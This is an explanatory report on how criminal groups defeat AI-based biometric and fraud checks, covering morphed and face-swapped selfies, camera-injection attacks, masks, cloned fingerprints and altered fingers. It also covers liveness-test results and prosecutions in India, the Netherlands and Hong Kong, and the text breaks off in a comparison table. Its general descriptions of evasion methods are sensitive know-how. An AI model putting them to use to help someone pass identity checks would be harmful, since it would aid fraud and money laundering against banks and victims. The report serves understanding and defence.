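# Attacks on AI systems by organised crime: evading biometric screening and disrupting economic infrastructure

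## What the checks decide and why criminals want to defeat them

Organised criminal groups attack AI systems to make automated checks give the wrong answer. These checks decide who can get access to a bank account, take out a loan or cross a border, and whether a port releases a container. Clerks and officers used to carry them out by eye, but machine-learning models now do much of this work. These models are programs that learn a rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. They compare a traveller's face with the photograph in a passport, score payments for signs of fraud and mark suspicious shapes in scanned bags. Systems that recognise people by a bodily or behavioural trait, such as the face, fingerprint, iris or voice, are called biometric systems.

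A policy brief from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's large border and police databases, lists some of the consequences a biometric check can have for an individual: officials may refuse the person entry to a country or open an investigation, and a company may deny them financial services. Criminal groups want to avoid all of these outcomes, and how they might try to do so depends on their aims.

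Criminals mostly want to defeat identity checks so that they have somewhere to put money. Europol's *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025), which the EU's police agency compiles from national investigations, calls money laundering the "backbone" of organised crime. In the textbook scheme, launderers bring illicit cash into the financial system, move it through enough transactions to hide where it came from, and then spend it on property or businesses that look legitimate. This is easier with accounts that do not lead back to the money's owner. Banks have to establish who their customers are (a process called "know your customer"), so a launderer needs either a real person willing to lend a name or a false identity that passes the check. Europol reports that recruiters use social media and gaming platforms to find young and vulnerable people to serve as money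 mules, who receive and pass on criminal funds. An account opened with a stolen identity serves the same purpose without involving a recruit who could later talk to the police. Once the money is in the financial system, the criminals will probably keep it, because authorities in the EU confiscate only about 2% of criminal proceeds.

Criminals can also make money directly by using a false identity to take out a loan, which leaves the debt with the person named on the contract. The personal data they need is plentiful, and Europol notes that criminals often exploit the same stolen data several times over a period of years. ASIS International's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime* reports that Europol's 2026 assessment of internet crime ranks fraud as the fastest-growing area of organised crime, with EU losses of $64.1 billion in 2025. That sum covers many kinds of cyber-enabled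 fraud, so it is not a measure of losses from defeated identity checks.

Europol describes document fraud as key to migrant smuggling by air, and cites a network that brought trafficking victims from China to Europe on fraudulent EU identity and travel documents. People already wanted by the police also have reasons to cross borders under another name. Most of the cocaine that enters the EU by the tonne comes in shipping containers, so traffickers have a continuing interest in which containers officers open.

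Criminals have long been able to get goods and people past checks by bribing staff. Europol describes payments to border guards and customs officers, and says that employees with access to digital systems have become prime targets. A group that can buy a port worker's login has little reason to study the weaknesses of a scanner's AI model. Technical attacks look more attractive where there is no employee to bribe, or where the same trick will work on every customer-facing app that uses the same product. These conditions fit opening a bank account by phone much better than moving a container through a port.

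### From a face to a decision

A biometric comparison begins when a sensor captures a sample, such as a photograph, a fingerprint image or a recording of speech. Software then reduces the sample to a template, a list of numbers for comparison. In a traditional fingerprint system, the numbers record the position and direction of minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. In a modern face system, a neural network produces the numbers, typically a few hundred per face, and no single number has an obvious meaning such as the width of the nose. Engineers train the network on many photographs until it produces lists that are much closer for two pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people.

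At enrolment the system stores a reference, which is either a template or an image from which it can compute one, such as the photograph on a passport chip. Later it captures a fresh sample, computes a second template and calculates a similarity score, which measures how alike the two templates are. For faces, a common score is the cosine of the angle between the templates, treated as arrows in a space of several hundred dimensions. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and is near 0 when they are unrelated. If the score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen, the system declares a match.

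Biometrics can be used for verification or identification. Verification is a one-to-one check that a person matches a stored or printed reference, as at an airport passport gate. Identification is a one-to-many search for a person in a database or watchlist. Europol's *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025) gives the example of a fingermark from a crime scene. The software compares the mark with every print on file and returns a list of candidates, each with a score, for an examiner to review.

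No two photographs of a person are quite the same. Light, age, glasses and camera angle all move the score, so genuine comparisons produce a spread of scores, comparisons between strangers produce another, and the two spreads overlap. Wherever the operator sets the threshold, some errors remain. Write s for the score and t for the threshold:

- False match rate = the probability that s ≥ t when the samples come from two different people.
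- False non-match rate = the probability that s < t when both samples come from the same person.

Raising the threshold t lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. The choice of t is partly commercial, because a bank that turns away too many honest applicants at the selfie stage loses customers, and it will notice that loss sooner than it notices the occasional impostor.

Suppose a bank sets a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. This is a strong barrier against a stranger with one stolen passport, but a criminal may have 1,000 stolen identities to choose from. The chance that at least one of them matches him by accident is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. With 7,000 identities, the chance rises to about 50%.

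That calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is not strictly true, because they all involve the same criminal's face and some faces match strangers more readily than others. The larger problem is that testers usually measure the rate on random pairs of strangers, none of whom is trying to impersonate anyone. A criminal can choose documents whose owners share his sex, age and general looks, which raises the rate. On the other hand, he would have to make a thousand applications, and a bank that searches each new applicant's face against earlier applicants has a fair chance of finding one face under several names. The 9.5% figure therefore does not predict what would happen at a real bank. It does show that a false match rate measures accidental matches between strangers rather than security. The rate also has no bearing on attacks that use a mask or a fabricated video.

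The same formula applies to watchlists. If a system compares an innocent traveller with 1,000 wanted people at the same false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the traveller has a 9.5% chance of setting off a false alarm. At an airport with 50,000 passengers a day, that would mean nearly 4,800 alarms, far more than any police post could investigate. An operator would have to tighten the threshold until the false match rate fell to about 1 in 10 million, which gives about five alarms a day. But a tighter threshold also raises the false non-match rate, so the system misses more wanted people.

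### Impersonation and concealment

The international standard that Europol follows distinguishes impostors, who try to be recognised as someone else, from concealers, who try not to be recognised as themselves. The two attacks, impersonation and concealment, depend on different errors. An impostor needs a false match with one particular reference. A concealer needs a false non-match, which can be achieved by anything that pushes the score below the threshold, so there is no need to resemble anyone else.

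The two kinds of check also differ in what follows when no match is found. If an impersonator does not match the passport, the gate stays shut and an officer comes over. A wanted person who does not match the watchlist triggers no response, like almost every innocent passer-by, so successful concealment leaves hardly any trace for investigators to count. Europol remarks that evaluations of biometric systems tend to consider only impersonators, although concealment is equally relevant to police work.

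A fugitive travelling on another person's passport has to match its photograph without matching his own entry on a watchlist. Security Management's *The Art and Science of Bypassing Biometric Screening* describes how such a fugitive could use a morph, a photograph blended from two people's faces so that it matches both. He would carry an accomplice's passport with a photograph that blends their faces.

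Some frauds involve neither kind of error. If a criminal applies for an account with a forged identity card that carries a stolen name and his own photograph, the face comparison correctly produces a match, because the selfie and the card show the same face. The bank has still accepted a customer under a stolen name, so any account of how these checks fail has to cover more than the face comparison.

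### Where a check can be attacked

Europol reproduces the same standard's diagram of eight points of attack. One is at the sensor, outside the digital system, and the other seven are inside it: four on the channels that carry data between components, two on the modules that extract and compare features, and one on the database of stored references. Engineers need that level of detail, but for people who buy or supervise such systems, a coarser division into document, sensor, channel, model and procedure is probably more useful, partly because it includes the document and the procedure, which the diagram leaves out.

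Every later comparison depends on the document, so a more accurate matching model only confirms a false reference more reliably. Some passport offices take the photograph live at the counter, while others accept a print from the applicant, which allows the applicant to submit a morph. Offices capture passport fingerprints live on site. Fraud can also start earlier, with a false birth certificate or another "breeder" document that an authority relies on when it issues a genuine passport.

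In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the sensor a false or altered biometric characteristic, such as a mask or a replica fingerprint. Manufacturers counter these attacks with presentation attack detection. This includes liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera.

An injection attack bypasses the sensor and feeds false data into the system in place of the sensor's data. The risk depends heavily on who owns the equipment. A border agency controls the camera in its gate and the cable behind it, but a bank that opens accounts remotely accepts images from the applicant's own phone. This is one reason why account opening now has a problem with deepfakes, which are images, video or voice recordings that a machine-learning model has made or altered to pass as a real person.

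Attacks on the model exploit how it learned. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that the model produces the wrong result, and poisoning means corrupting its training data. Criminals can also try to evade a model that scores payments by working out roughly what score triggers an alarm and keeping every transfer's score below it.

The procedure is everything arranged around the software, including how many attempts an applicant gets, what happens after a failed match, who may override the result, and how a customer who claims to have lost a phone gets back into an account. Bribery exploits weaknesses in the procedure. Europol points out another weakness, a mismatch between identity documents and remote checks. Authorities designed the documents for trained staff to inspect with ultraviolet lamps, magnifiers and chip readers, and a photograph of a passport sent over the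 internet preserves very little of what those staff would examine. Security Management quotes Europol as advising that strengthening one part "may be pointless if the other parts are not equally strong".

Stolen reference data is relevant to all five. In a technology brief, eu-LISA argues that biometrics are harder to abuse than passwords or passports because they depend on what a person is, rather than what the person knows or carries. That seems right for casual misuse, such as sharing a password or borrowing a card. The argument is less reassuring after a breach, because a bank can replace a customer's password but not their face. Europol also warns that biometric data stolen from a weakly protected system may help an attacker against a well-protected one.

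### What forecasters expected in 2020

Two publications from 2020 shaped discussion of criminal attacks on AI, and both forecast crimes more than they recorded them. *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell and colleagues, 2020) reported on a two-day workshop in February 2019 that looked up to 15 years ahead. Its 31 delegates, mostly based in the UK, were 14 academics, 7 people from companies and 10 from police, defence and other parts of government. In small groups, they wrote possible crimes on notes and arranged them on grids whose columns held 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 notes, so that only one crime could take the most serious place. They filled separate grids for harm, criminal profit, achievability and difficulty of defeat.

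The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the scores across groups and put the four qualities on a common scale. They then gave each of 18 crimes a severity equal to the smaller of two sums: achievability plus difficulty of defeat, and harm plus profit. Both sums must be high for a crime to rank high, so a catastrophe that nobody could bring about scores low.

Delegates ranked faked audio and video of real people highest. They also put disrupting AI-controlled systems, including those that oversee financial transactions, in the highest band, but scored it lower on achievability because an attacker would typically need detailed knowledge of the system or access to it. They placed market manipulation, meaning trading patterns intended to damage a competitor, a currency or the whole economic system, in the middle band. They thought it could be very harmful but would be very hard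 to do, because trading at that scale is expensive and markets are difficult to simulate. Tricking face recognition was also in the middle band, with below-average scores for harm and profit, because delegates thought it would mostly enable "relatively small-scale crimes".

These rankings are the opinions of delegates at one meeting, and Caldwell and colleagues had too little data to analyse in detail how the groups differed. The ranking of face recognition also looks doubtful because it treats each deception as a complete crime. That is reasonable when someone unlocks a stolen phone, but an account opened under a false name is more like a tool, valuable for the money that later passes through it, and a laundering network can use a great many. If delegates had ranked the supply of such accounts instead of the single deception, face recognition might well have placed higher.

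The security company Trend Micro, the United Nations' crime research institute UNICRI and the EU police agency Europol published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2020 (UNICRI, 2020). The report separates malicious "uses" of AI, where criminals employ a model as a tool, from "abuses", where they attack or circumvent someone else's model. It also separates present cases, which had documentation or research behind them, from future ones, which it defines as having no evidence or literature yet.

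Nearly all the scenarios closest to this subject were counted as future ones. The three organisations imagined criminals who combine synthetic faces and voices to pass banks' video identity checks at scale, who learn the alert thresholds of anti-fraud systems and stay just below them, who evade face recognition, and who manipulate automated stock trading. The line between present and future was less clear than the definition suggests. In the passage on bank checks, the organisations mention anecdotal reports of attackers who had already altered live video to insert fake identity documents. Elsewhere they cite reports of criminals who kept to normal working hours and familiar network addresses when they used hacked accounts.

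Part of this has come true. In 2020, Caldwell and colleagues wrote that convincing fakes followed a fixed script and that interactive ones were still to come. By 2025, Europol was describing deepfakes that impersonate people in live video.

### Europol's judgement in 2025

In its biometrics report, Europol describes biometric recognition systems as "generally robust" and says that most of the vulnerabilities in the academic literature are still at the laboratory stage. It presents its catalogue of attacks as a way to catch attempts early, and asks readers not to conclude from it that the systems are weak. The announcement of the report, *Preventing the abuse of biometric recognition technology*, adds the condition that operators must secure and implement the systems correctly.

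Europol's assessment is the most authoritative general one available from a police body, but its scope is narrow. It covers presentation attacks on four traits (fingerprint, face, iris and voice) and expressly excludes attacks inside the digital system. It therefore omits injection attacks, along with most of what can go wrong in the procedure. Its judgement also does not apply equally to all systems. Europol expects heavily regulated and tested police systems to be far less susceptible than commercial products whose makers put price ahead of security, and commercial products protect many of the accounts launderers want.

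The phrase about the laboratory stage also describes what academics have published, which is not the same as what criminals have done. Europol has sounded more worried about criminal activity elsewhere. Biometric Update's *Europol IOCTA cybercrime report reveals growing use of AI models* summarises the agency's 2025 assessment of internet crime, which says criminals are actively exploiting the imperfections of AI to find new methods of attack and evade detection. Its examples include deepfake impersonation using harvested photographs. The two positions are compatible if criminals try often but seldom succeed against well-run systems, though there are no good figures to test this. Biometric Update's *Europol publishes guidance on preventing presentation attacks* notes that no unified system exists for reporting attacks on biometric systems and that police forces use different codes for them.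 If an investigator records a fooled fingerprint reader as an ordinary access breach, later counts of biometric attacks will miss it.

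## False faces, fingerprints and eyes shown to the sensor

A face matcher calculates how alike two faces are, so it will give a good photograph of a bank customer a high score even if a thief is holding it up to the camera. Better training does not solve this and may make it worse. Engineers want the network to produce nearly the same template for a person in sunlight, in an office and ten years later, so they train it to ignore whatever differs between those pictures. The slight blur of a printed photograph is one more difference to ignore. Fingerprint templates leave out even more, because a list of minutiae does not record whether the ridges belong to living skin.

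Presentation attack detection checks whether the sensor has been shown a copy, which the matcher does not do. It uses either the same capture or an extra measurement taken at the same moment. An impostor with a copy then has to get past both the matcher and the detector. If the matcher accepts 95% of one kind of copy and the detector accepts 2%, about 1.9% get past both, assuming that fooling one program does not change a copy's chance of fooling the other.

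### What gives a copy away

Some devices measure something that a flat picture cannot reproduce. A depth sensor records the distance to each part of the face, so it can detect that a printed photo or a phone screen is flat. Infrared cameras use differences in how skin, paper and glass reflect infrared light, and some fingerprint readers shine light into the finger to look for signs of blood flow. Depth sensors are less useful against a mask, because it also has a raised nose and cheeks. Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues note in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) that extra hardware adds cost and complexity, and that most face recognition systems still rely on ordinary colour images. A bank whose customers apply from home can use only the sensors in their phones.

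Software methods look for traces of a copy in the ordinary image. Early ones used features that engineers chose by hand, such as skin texture, blur, distorted colours and reflections. Others estimated the pulse from tiny changes in facial colour, which a printed photograph lacks. Most recent methods train a neural network to tell real faces from attacks, using labelled examples of both.

These checks can be passive or active. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) defines a passive check as one that analyses an image or video after capture, and an active check as one that requires the user to do something in real time, such as blink or move the head. The survey *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes another method, in which an app changes the colour of the phone's screen during capture and looks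 for the changing light on the user's face. A still picture cannot respond to an instruction, but someone in a mask can turn their head, so an active challenge alone is a weak defence against masks. Injection attacks, which bypass the camera, are a separate problem.

### The two error rates

Suppose the detector gives each capture a score g, which is higher the more genuine the capture looks, and accepts it if g reaches a threshold u. Testers present a known number of attacks and genuine users and count the mistakes:

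- APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) = attacks accepted ÷ all attacks presented. It estimates the probability that g ≥ u when the capture is an attack.
- BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate) = genuine captures flagged as attacks ÷ all genuine captures. It estimates the probability that g < u when the capture is genuine.

As with a matcher's threshold, raising u lowers the first rate and raises the second. Manasa and colleagues measured this trade-off when they tested published detectors on photorealistic masks. One detector flagged 13.6% of genuine captures when its threshold was set to let through 10% of the attacks, and 16.5% when it was set to let through only 5%.

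BPCER affects security as well as convenience. If 100 of a bank's 100,000 applicants were attackers, a detector with an APCER of 3.3% and a BPCER of 4.8%, the rates of one of the better systems in a recent US government test, would flag about 97 attackers and about 4,800 honest people. Because 98% of the flags would be false, the bank could hardly treat a flag as proof of fraud, and would probably let everyone flagged try again, including the attackers. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 29% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Repeated attempts with the same mask are not independent, so the real figure is probably lower, but allowing unlimited retries still makes the detector less effective.

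### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

The US Department of Homeland Security ran that test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, at the Maryland Test Facility in 2025. The results of its liveness phase came out in March 2026, after phases on face matching and identity documents. According to Paravision (2026), a participating company, the liveness phase involved 645 volunteers and three phones: the iPhone 14, the Samsung Galaxy S22 and the Google Pixel 7. The testers sorted attacks into three classes by the effort they require. Class A covers printouts and screen replays, class B covers masks and cut-out photographs, and class C covers attacks that need specialised hardware or more money.

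Six active and 12 passive systems took part, and the two groups were tested differently. Identy.io (2026) explains in *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* that volunteers used the active systems through the whole capture process, while the passive systems analysed samples the testers had already collected. The results for active systems therefore include any trouble people had with the app. The "active" label also does not mean that a system requires gestures, since Identy.io's product in that group requires none.

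Few systems did well on both error rates. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive systems met the department's limit for BPCER, but only one met its limit for APCER. That system, made by Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and flagged about 0.5% of genuine users. Paravision puts the next-best passive system's APCER at eight times its own, or roughly 14%. Of the six active systems, three met the limit for APCER and two met the 5% limit for BPCER. Only one, from the French company Idemia, met both, with the 3.3% and 4.8% in the example above. Identy.io's system accepted no attacks but flagged 6% of genuine users.

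The APCER figures look worse than an average would. Incode, another participant, explains that each figure is a system's error rate for the single worst attack subtype within its worst class. A system with a published APCER of 14% may have stopped every other kind of attack. Incode had an interest in pointing this out, since its passive system came second. But the worst case is also what should concern a bank, because criminals who discover which attack works will keep using it.

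The most demanding attacks did not always work best, either. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* describes a passive system from the American company Aware that stopped every class C attack but still exceeded the APCER limit, so it must have let through too many of the simpler ones. Identy.io says that several systems remained vulnerable to class A attacks. The classes rank attacks by what they demand of the attacker, and a detector trained to recognise elaborate masks may still fail to detect a face shown on a screen.

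Much of this detail comes from companies that were pleased with their scores. The department published the results under aliases, so a buyer cannot tell whether a product is one of the systems that did badly. That may change with the third Rally. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports that the department plans to name the participants in that round, and that the second Rally will use harder datasets.

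### Age, light and the earlier demonstration

Before the Rally, the department ran a Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, whose liveness phase took place in 2024. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that the six active systems wrongly flagged between 3.5% and 58.6% of genuine users, and that none met the limit.

| | Demonstration (2024) | Rally (2025) |
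|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 661 | 645 |
| Systems | 6 active, 15 passive | 6 active, 12 passive |
| Limit for BPCER | 3% | 5% |
| Active systems within that limit | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Passive systems within that limit | 9 of 15 | 8 of 12 |
| Systems that stopped every attack | 2 active, 2 passive | 1 active |

These numbers are weak evidence of a trend, because the department relaxed the BPCER limit between the two tests and the field of entrants changed. The relaxed limit alone could account for the two active systems that passed in 2025. Products on the market did vary widely in the demonstration. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, the median error rate on printouts and screen replays was 2%, and one system's was 88%.

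The demonstration also provides the best figures on age. Active systems made errors with 9% of genuine users aged 18 to 45 and with 20% of those aged 46 and over. The testers paired each of the six active systems with two kinds of phone, and BPCER was significantly higher for older people in 10 of the 12 pairings. They found no consistent differences by gender, race or skin tone. For the Rally, Paravision, which competes with those systems, says the department reported higher error rates among older users for some active systems, but it gives no figures.

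The gap is unfair to older customers and may also weaken security. A bank has to offer people its app rejects another way to prove their identity, perhaps a phone call or a more lenient review, and an impostor can ask for it too.

Lighting can matter even more than age. Howard and colleagues, who work with the department on these tests, photographed 634 volunteers in September 2024 and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to flag about 1% of genuine users. Seven systems kept BPCER below 3% on every phone when a staff member guided the volunteer in office light. Four did so when volunteers used an automatic capture app by themselves, and only one did when staff guided them in near-darkness. Another system flagged nobody in office light, but in the dark it flagged 66% of users on the iPhone and 4% on the Samsung.

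The researchers measured only errors with genuine users, so the results do not show whether poor light also helps attackers. The demonstration had tested passive systems on well-lit pictures taken under staff supervision, so its BPCER figures for them are probably lower than a bank would see with customers in dim rooms. A bank that turns away many honest applicants will be tempted to loosen the threshold, which would raise its APCER.

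### Attacks missing from the training data

A detector learns whatever separates the real faces from the attacks in its training set. If all the attacks are printed photographs and phone screens, it can do very well by learning the dot patterns of printers and the pixel grids of displays. A mask has neither, so the detector may score it as genuine even when a person nearby would recognise it at once.

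Researchers try to measure this weakness by testing detectors on datasets they were not trained on. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) follows a common protocol of training a detector on three public datasets and testing it on a fourth. The four datasets date from 2012 to 2017, and the attacks in them are mainly printed photographs and screen replays. The protocol is therefore a fair test of how well a detector works with new cameras, rooms and people, but a weaker test of how well it works against a new kind of attack.

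Manasa and colleagues came closer to testing a new kind of attack. They ran five published detectors, none of them trained on these masks, on more than 51,000 images of 28 masks and 3,760 images of real faces. They report the equal error rate, which is the value at which APCER and BPCER are equal. When volunteers wore the masks, it ranged from 2% for the best detector to 17% for the worst. In a second arrangement it ranged from 4% to 28%, and a different detector did best.

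The variation within a single method is perhaps more worrying. The researchers tested four versions of each detector, which differed only in their training data. For the weakest method, the standard deviation across versions was larger than the average error, so some versions did far better than others. A buyer who knew which published method a product uses would therefore still know little about how it will handle a new mask. It was a small experiment, using one model of phone in an indoor office, and commercial systems may use much larger private collections of training data. The experiment also tested only the detector, whereas an impostor's mask must both fool the detector and match the victim.

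Another approach is to train a model only on real faces and flag anything that differs from them. This requires no examples of attacks, so in principle it can catch new ones. But images from an unfamiliar camera or a dark room also differ from the training data, so the model can flag honest users instead.

### Cloned fingerprints in Indian payments

India has some of the clearest police evidence of criminals using presentation attacks for money. Its national identity scheme, Aadhaar, links a 12-digit number to a person's fingerprints, irises and photograph. The Aadhaar-enabled Payment System lets people withdraw money from their bank accounts with that number and a fingerprint, usually through a local agent with a fingerprint reader. The service is popular in the countryside, where bank branches can be far away. A criminal who has someone's Aadhaar number and a copy of their fingerprint can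 withdraw their money without a bank card or PIN.

NDTV (2021) reported that police in the northern state of Haryana had arrested five people on suspicion of emptying accounts with cloned fingerprints. The police linked the group to 43 cases and recovered a biometric reader and 270 SIM cards. Police in Kadapa, Andhra Pradesh, arrested five people over the theft of 59 million rupees (roughly $700,000), according to The News Minute's *Aadhaar-enabled payment system fraud exposed in AP*. These are police accusations at the time of arrest, and some details may not have stood up in court. Still, the problem was large enough for the Home Ministry to warn a parliamentary committee about withdrawals with "dummy fingers", according to Biometric Update's *India envisages additional measures against growing Aadhaar-enabled payments fraud*.

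The fingerprint reader seized in Haryana helps to explain why the fraud worked. According to The Tribune's *Online fraud cases with cloned fingerprints on rise*, fraudsters open an account with a payment platform and start the transactions themselves. They do not have to deceive a shopkeeper, because nobody else is watching the reader. The state's crime branch asked government departments to look for thumbprint leaks and advised people who seldom used the payment system to switch it off, which is one of the few precautions available to people whose prints have already leaked.

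UIDAI, the authority that runs Aadhaar, added a liveness test to its fingerprint check and began combining the image of the finger with its minutiae, where previously either one was enough, according to Deccan Herald's *UIDAI rolls out new security system for Aadhaar authentication*. The combination makes sense because an image preserves details of the skin's surface that a list of ridge endings leaves out. Attackers can adapt to a new detector or switch to another trait. In 2025 UIDAI invited developers to submit tools that detect masks, deepfakes and other spoofing in Aadhaar's face authentication, according to Digital India, the government's technology programme.

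### Altered fingers and dilated pupils at the border

The Indian cases involved impersonation. Deported people who return to a country need to hide their identity instead, and in the 2000s some managed to do so at Japanese and Emirati borders.

Japan began taking fingerprints from most foreign arrivals in November 2007 and comparing them with those of people it had deported. Japanese newspapers later reported that a South Korean woman who had been deported got past the border scanner in 2008 with her fingertips covered. In 2009, Tokyo police arrested a Chinese woman who had been deported and then got past the scanner with surgically altered fingerprints. They had detained her over an allegedly sham marriage and noticed scars on her fingers.

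A detector that looks for artificial material may notice a covered finger. Surgically altered fingerprints are harder to detect, because the finger is alive and belongs to the traveller. Software can look for ridge patterns that scars have broken or displaced, and refer the traveller to an officer who examines the hand. It has to allow for manual workers and burn victims, whose fingerprints may look damaged for innocent reasons.

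The United Arab Emirates began screening arrivals by iris in the early 2000s, and some people it had expelled came back with artificially dilated pupils. A very wide pupil squeezes the iris into a thin ring, which leaves less of the pattern to compare and lowers the similarity score. Because the eye is real, a check for fake irises would not detect the dilation. The authorities had the software measure the pupil against the iris, and officers held back travellers with abnormally wide pupils until they could repeat the scan.

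That remedy depended on having staff who could keep a traveller waiting. Officers can also see the edge of a mask that lies outside the camera's frame, and a traveller who fails the check cannot walk away and try again. But both women in Japan passed through immigration control, where nobody examined their fingers closely enough. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* points out that criminals who attack an online identity check work in private, at little cost, and can keep trying.

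## Faked selfies and video in remote account opening

A customer who opens an account at a bank branch hands an identity document to an employee, who can tilt it, feel it and look at the customer. In remote onboarding, the customer sends the bank pictures of the document and of their face, and often no employee looks at either. The pictures come from the customer's phone, which can run any software the customer installs alongside the bank's app.

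### Four steps on the applicant's phone

Remote onboarding usually begins with a document check. The applicant photographs a passport or identity card, and software reads the text, compares the layout and typeface with genuine specimens, and checks that the printed details are consistent. Many documents also carry check digits calculated from the document number and dates, so an invented number is likely to fail. These tests catch careless forgeries but are much weaker against a picture of a real card on which only the portrait has changed, because the name, number and check digits are all genuine.

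The document check may well be the weakest step. The Remote Identity Validation Rally, the US government test whose liveness results varied widely, also tested seven systems on documents, and none proved robust.

Next, software compares the selfie with the portrait on the document. The Rally tested 16 systems that do this, using 1,632 volunteers. An inaccurate system lets one person use another's unaltered passport, but accuracy doesn't help against a forger who has put his own photograph on the document.

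The third step is the liveness check. In the fourth, the bank's software combines the results and accepts or rejects the applicant, or refers the case to an employee.

A fraudster has two ways to make the selfie match the photo on the identity document. He can alter the selfie to resemble the victim's photo, or alter the document to show his own face. Defenders need to know which method they are facing, because in the second the selfie shows a real, live person and a liveness check will correctly pass him.

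### Pictures that bypass the lens

If a fraudster holds a doctored selfie up to the phone's camera, the detector might detect the paper or screen. An injection attack avoids that risk by bypassing the camera. One method uses a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a real camera. Many people use virtual cameras for innocent purposes, such as changing the background in video calls.

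An injected video has none of the printer dots or pixel grids that reveal a printed photo or a screen, because nobody held one up to the camera. It may even look cleaner than a real customer's selfie taken in poor light. It can contain other traces, such as flicker or a visible edge where the false face joins the real head, but a detector has to learn those separately. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* that detectors trained on older deepfakes perform poorly on new ones.

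The international standard for testing presentation attack detection does not cover injection through a virtual camera. A product can therefore achieve very low error rates (APCER and BPCER) without being tested against injected video.

An active test asks the user to follow an instruction chosen at random, such as turning his head. Injected video that was recorded in advance cannot do this, but a live face swap can. The fraudster sits in front of his own camera, and software replaces his face with the victim's but keeps his movements, so the false face turns when he does. Firc and colleagues cite earlier research in which injected video got through commercial services, including some that advertised an active test.

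### The ABN AMRO accounts

The best-documented prosecution comes from the Netherlands. On 17 June 2026 the Amsterdam District Court sentenced a man to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, for opening accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO with edited pictures of real people, according to Dutch newspaper reports from that day relayed by the news aggregator Drimble in *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026). The date 31 March, sometimes attached to the case, is when the court was due to give judgment, according to DutchNews.nl's trial report, *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*. The number of accounts went from 46 at trial to 47 in reports of the judgment. Prosecutors had asked for €6,240 in compensation for the bank, and the court awarded a little over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN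 Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026).

ABN AMRO asked applicants for a photograph of an identity document and a selfie. Some of the documents the man used came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam and sent a copy of their identity papers when asked. With them he submitted doctored images of his own face. According to *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, an analysis by Brightside, a company that sells security training, he blended his features with the photograph on each victim's document. The result looked enough like the victim to pass the face-matching check.

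The bank began an investigation after the offender carelessly paired a woman's identity document with a selfie that showed a man's face. That application exposed the rest. Brightside adds that a human reviewer noticed the mismatch after the automated check had missed it. This is plausible, because face-matching software does not separately check whether both faces look male or female. If the blended image kept enough of the woman's features, its score could pass the threshold even though the picture looked wrong to a person. A rule that compared apparent sex with the document would be a poor remedy, because it would have caught this application but missed all those with male documents, and it would have caused trouble for transgender customers.

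The case shows that doctored selfies can pass a real bank's checks dozens of times, but according to Brightside, public reports do not establish whether he uploaded them or injected them into the camera feed.

He told the court that he knew nothing about deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that somebody else had taken over his computer remotely and produced the images. Investigators had found several of the photographs and documents on his phone, he had transferred money to some of the accounts, and the court convicted him. It now seems less likely that he acted alone. Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank* reports the arrest on 28 October of a 38-year-old man suspected of defrauding a bank with false identity documents, and mentions a co-suspect who was sentenced to two and a half years in June. The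 broadcaster does not name the bank, but the co-suspect's sentence and its month match this case. The 38-year-old has not been convicted.

### Lost identity cards in Hong Kong

Hong Kong's cases have involved groups from the start. In August 2023 police announced the territory's first arrests for using face-swapping to take out loans in other people's names. According to RTHK's *Police bust first deepfake-powered fraud case* (2023), the six people arrested had allegedly impersonated the owners of lost identity cards. They made dozens of attempts, but only applications worth HK$200,000 (about $25,000) succeeded.

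A group that police broke up in April 2025 was far more successful, using at least 21 lost cards to make 44 applications for bank accounts, of which 30 were approved. Police arrested eight people and alleged that the leader and core members belonged to triads, Hong Kong's traditional criminal societies. The South China Morning Post's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025) reports that the group obtained HK$860,000 (about $110,000) in loans and card purchases through the accounts.

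In half of the 30 successful applications, the group had used AI to merge a fraudster's face with the cardholder's. In the other half, it had simply replaced the cardholder's photograph with the fraudster's. Police did not say how many of the 14 failures involved each method, so the success rates may differ. Better detection of deepfake selfies would have done little to stop either method, because the group altered the card and then sent a selfie of the fraudster.

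Police found the same approach again in October 2025. A second group sent 23 applications to seven banks and payment platforms and opened 19 accounts, according to The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate arresting 22*, which also reports that some suspects had triad links. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ13*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2026, reports 23 arrests and values the loans and credit cards at about HK$220,000. More than HK$190 million of criminal proceeds passed through "stooge accounts", whose holders were among those arrested. The group therefore seems to have moved most of its money through accounts lent by real people and earned comparatively little from the deepfakes.

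| | Amsterdam | Hong Kong, April 2025 | Hong Kong, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One convicted, a second suspect in custody | Eight arrested | 22 or 23 arrested |
| Accounts opened | 46 or 47 | 30 from 44 applications | 19 from 23 applications |
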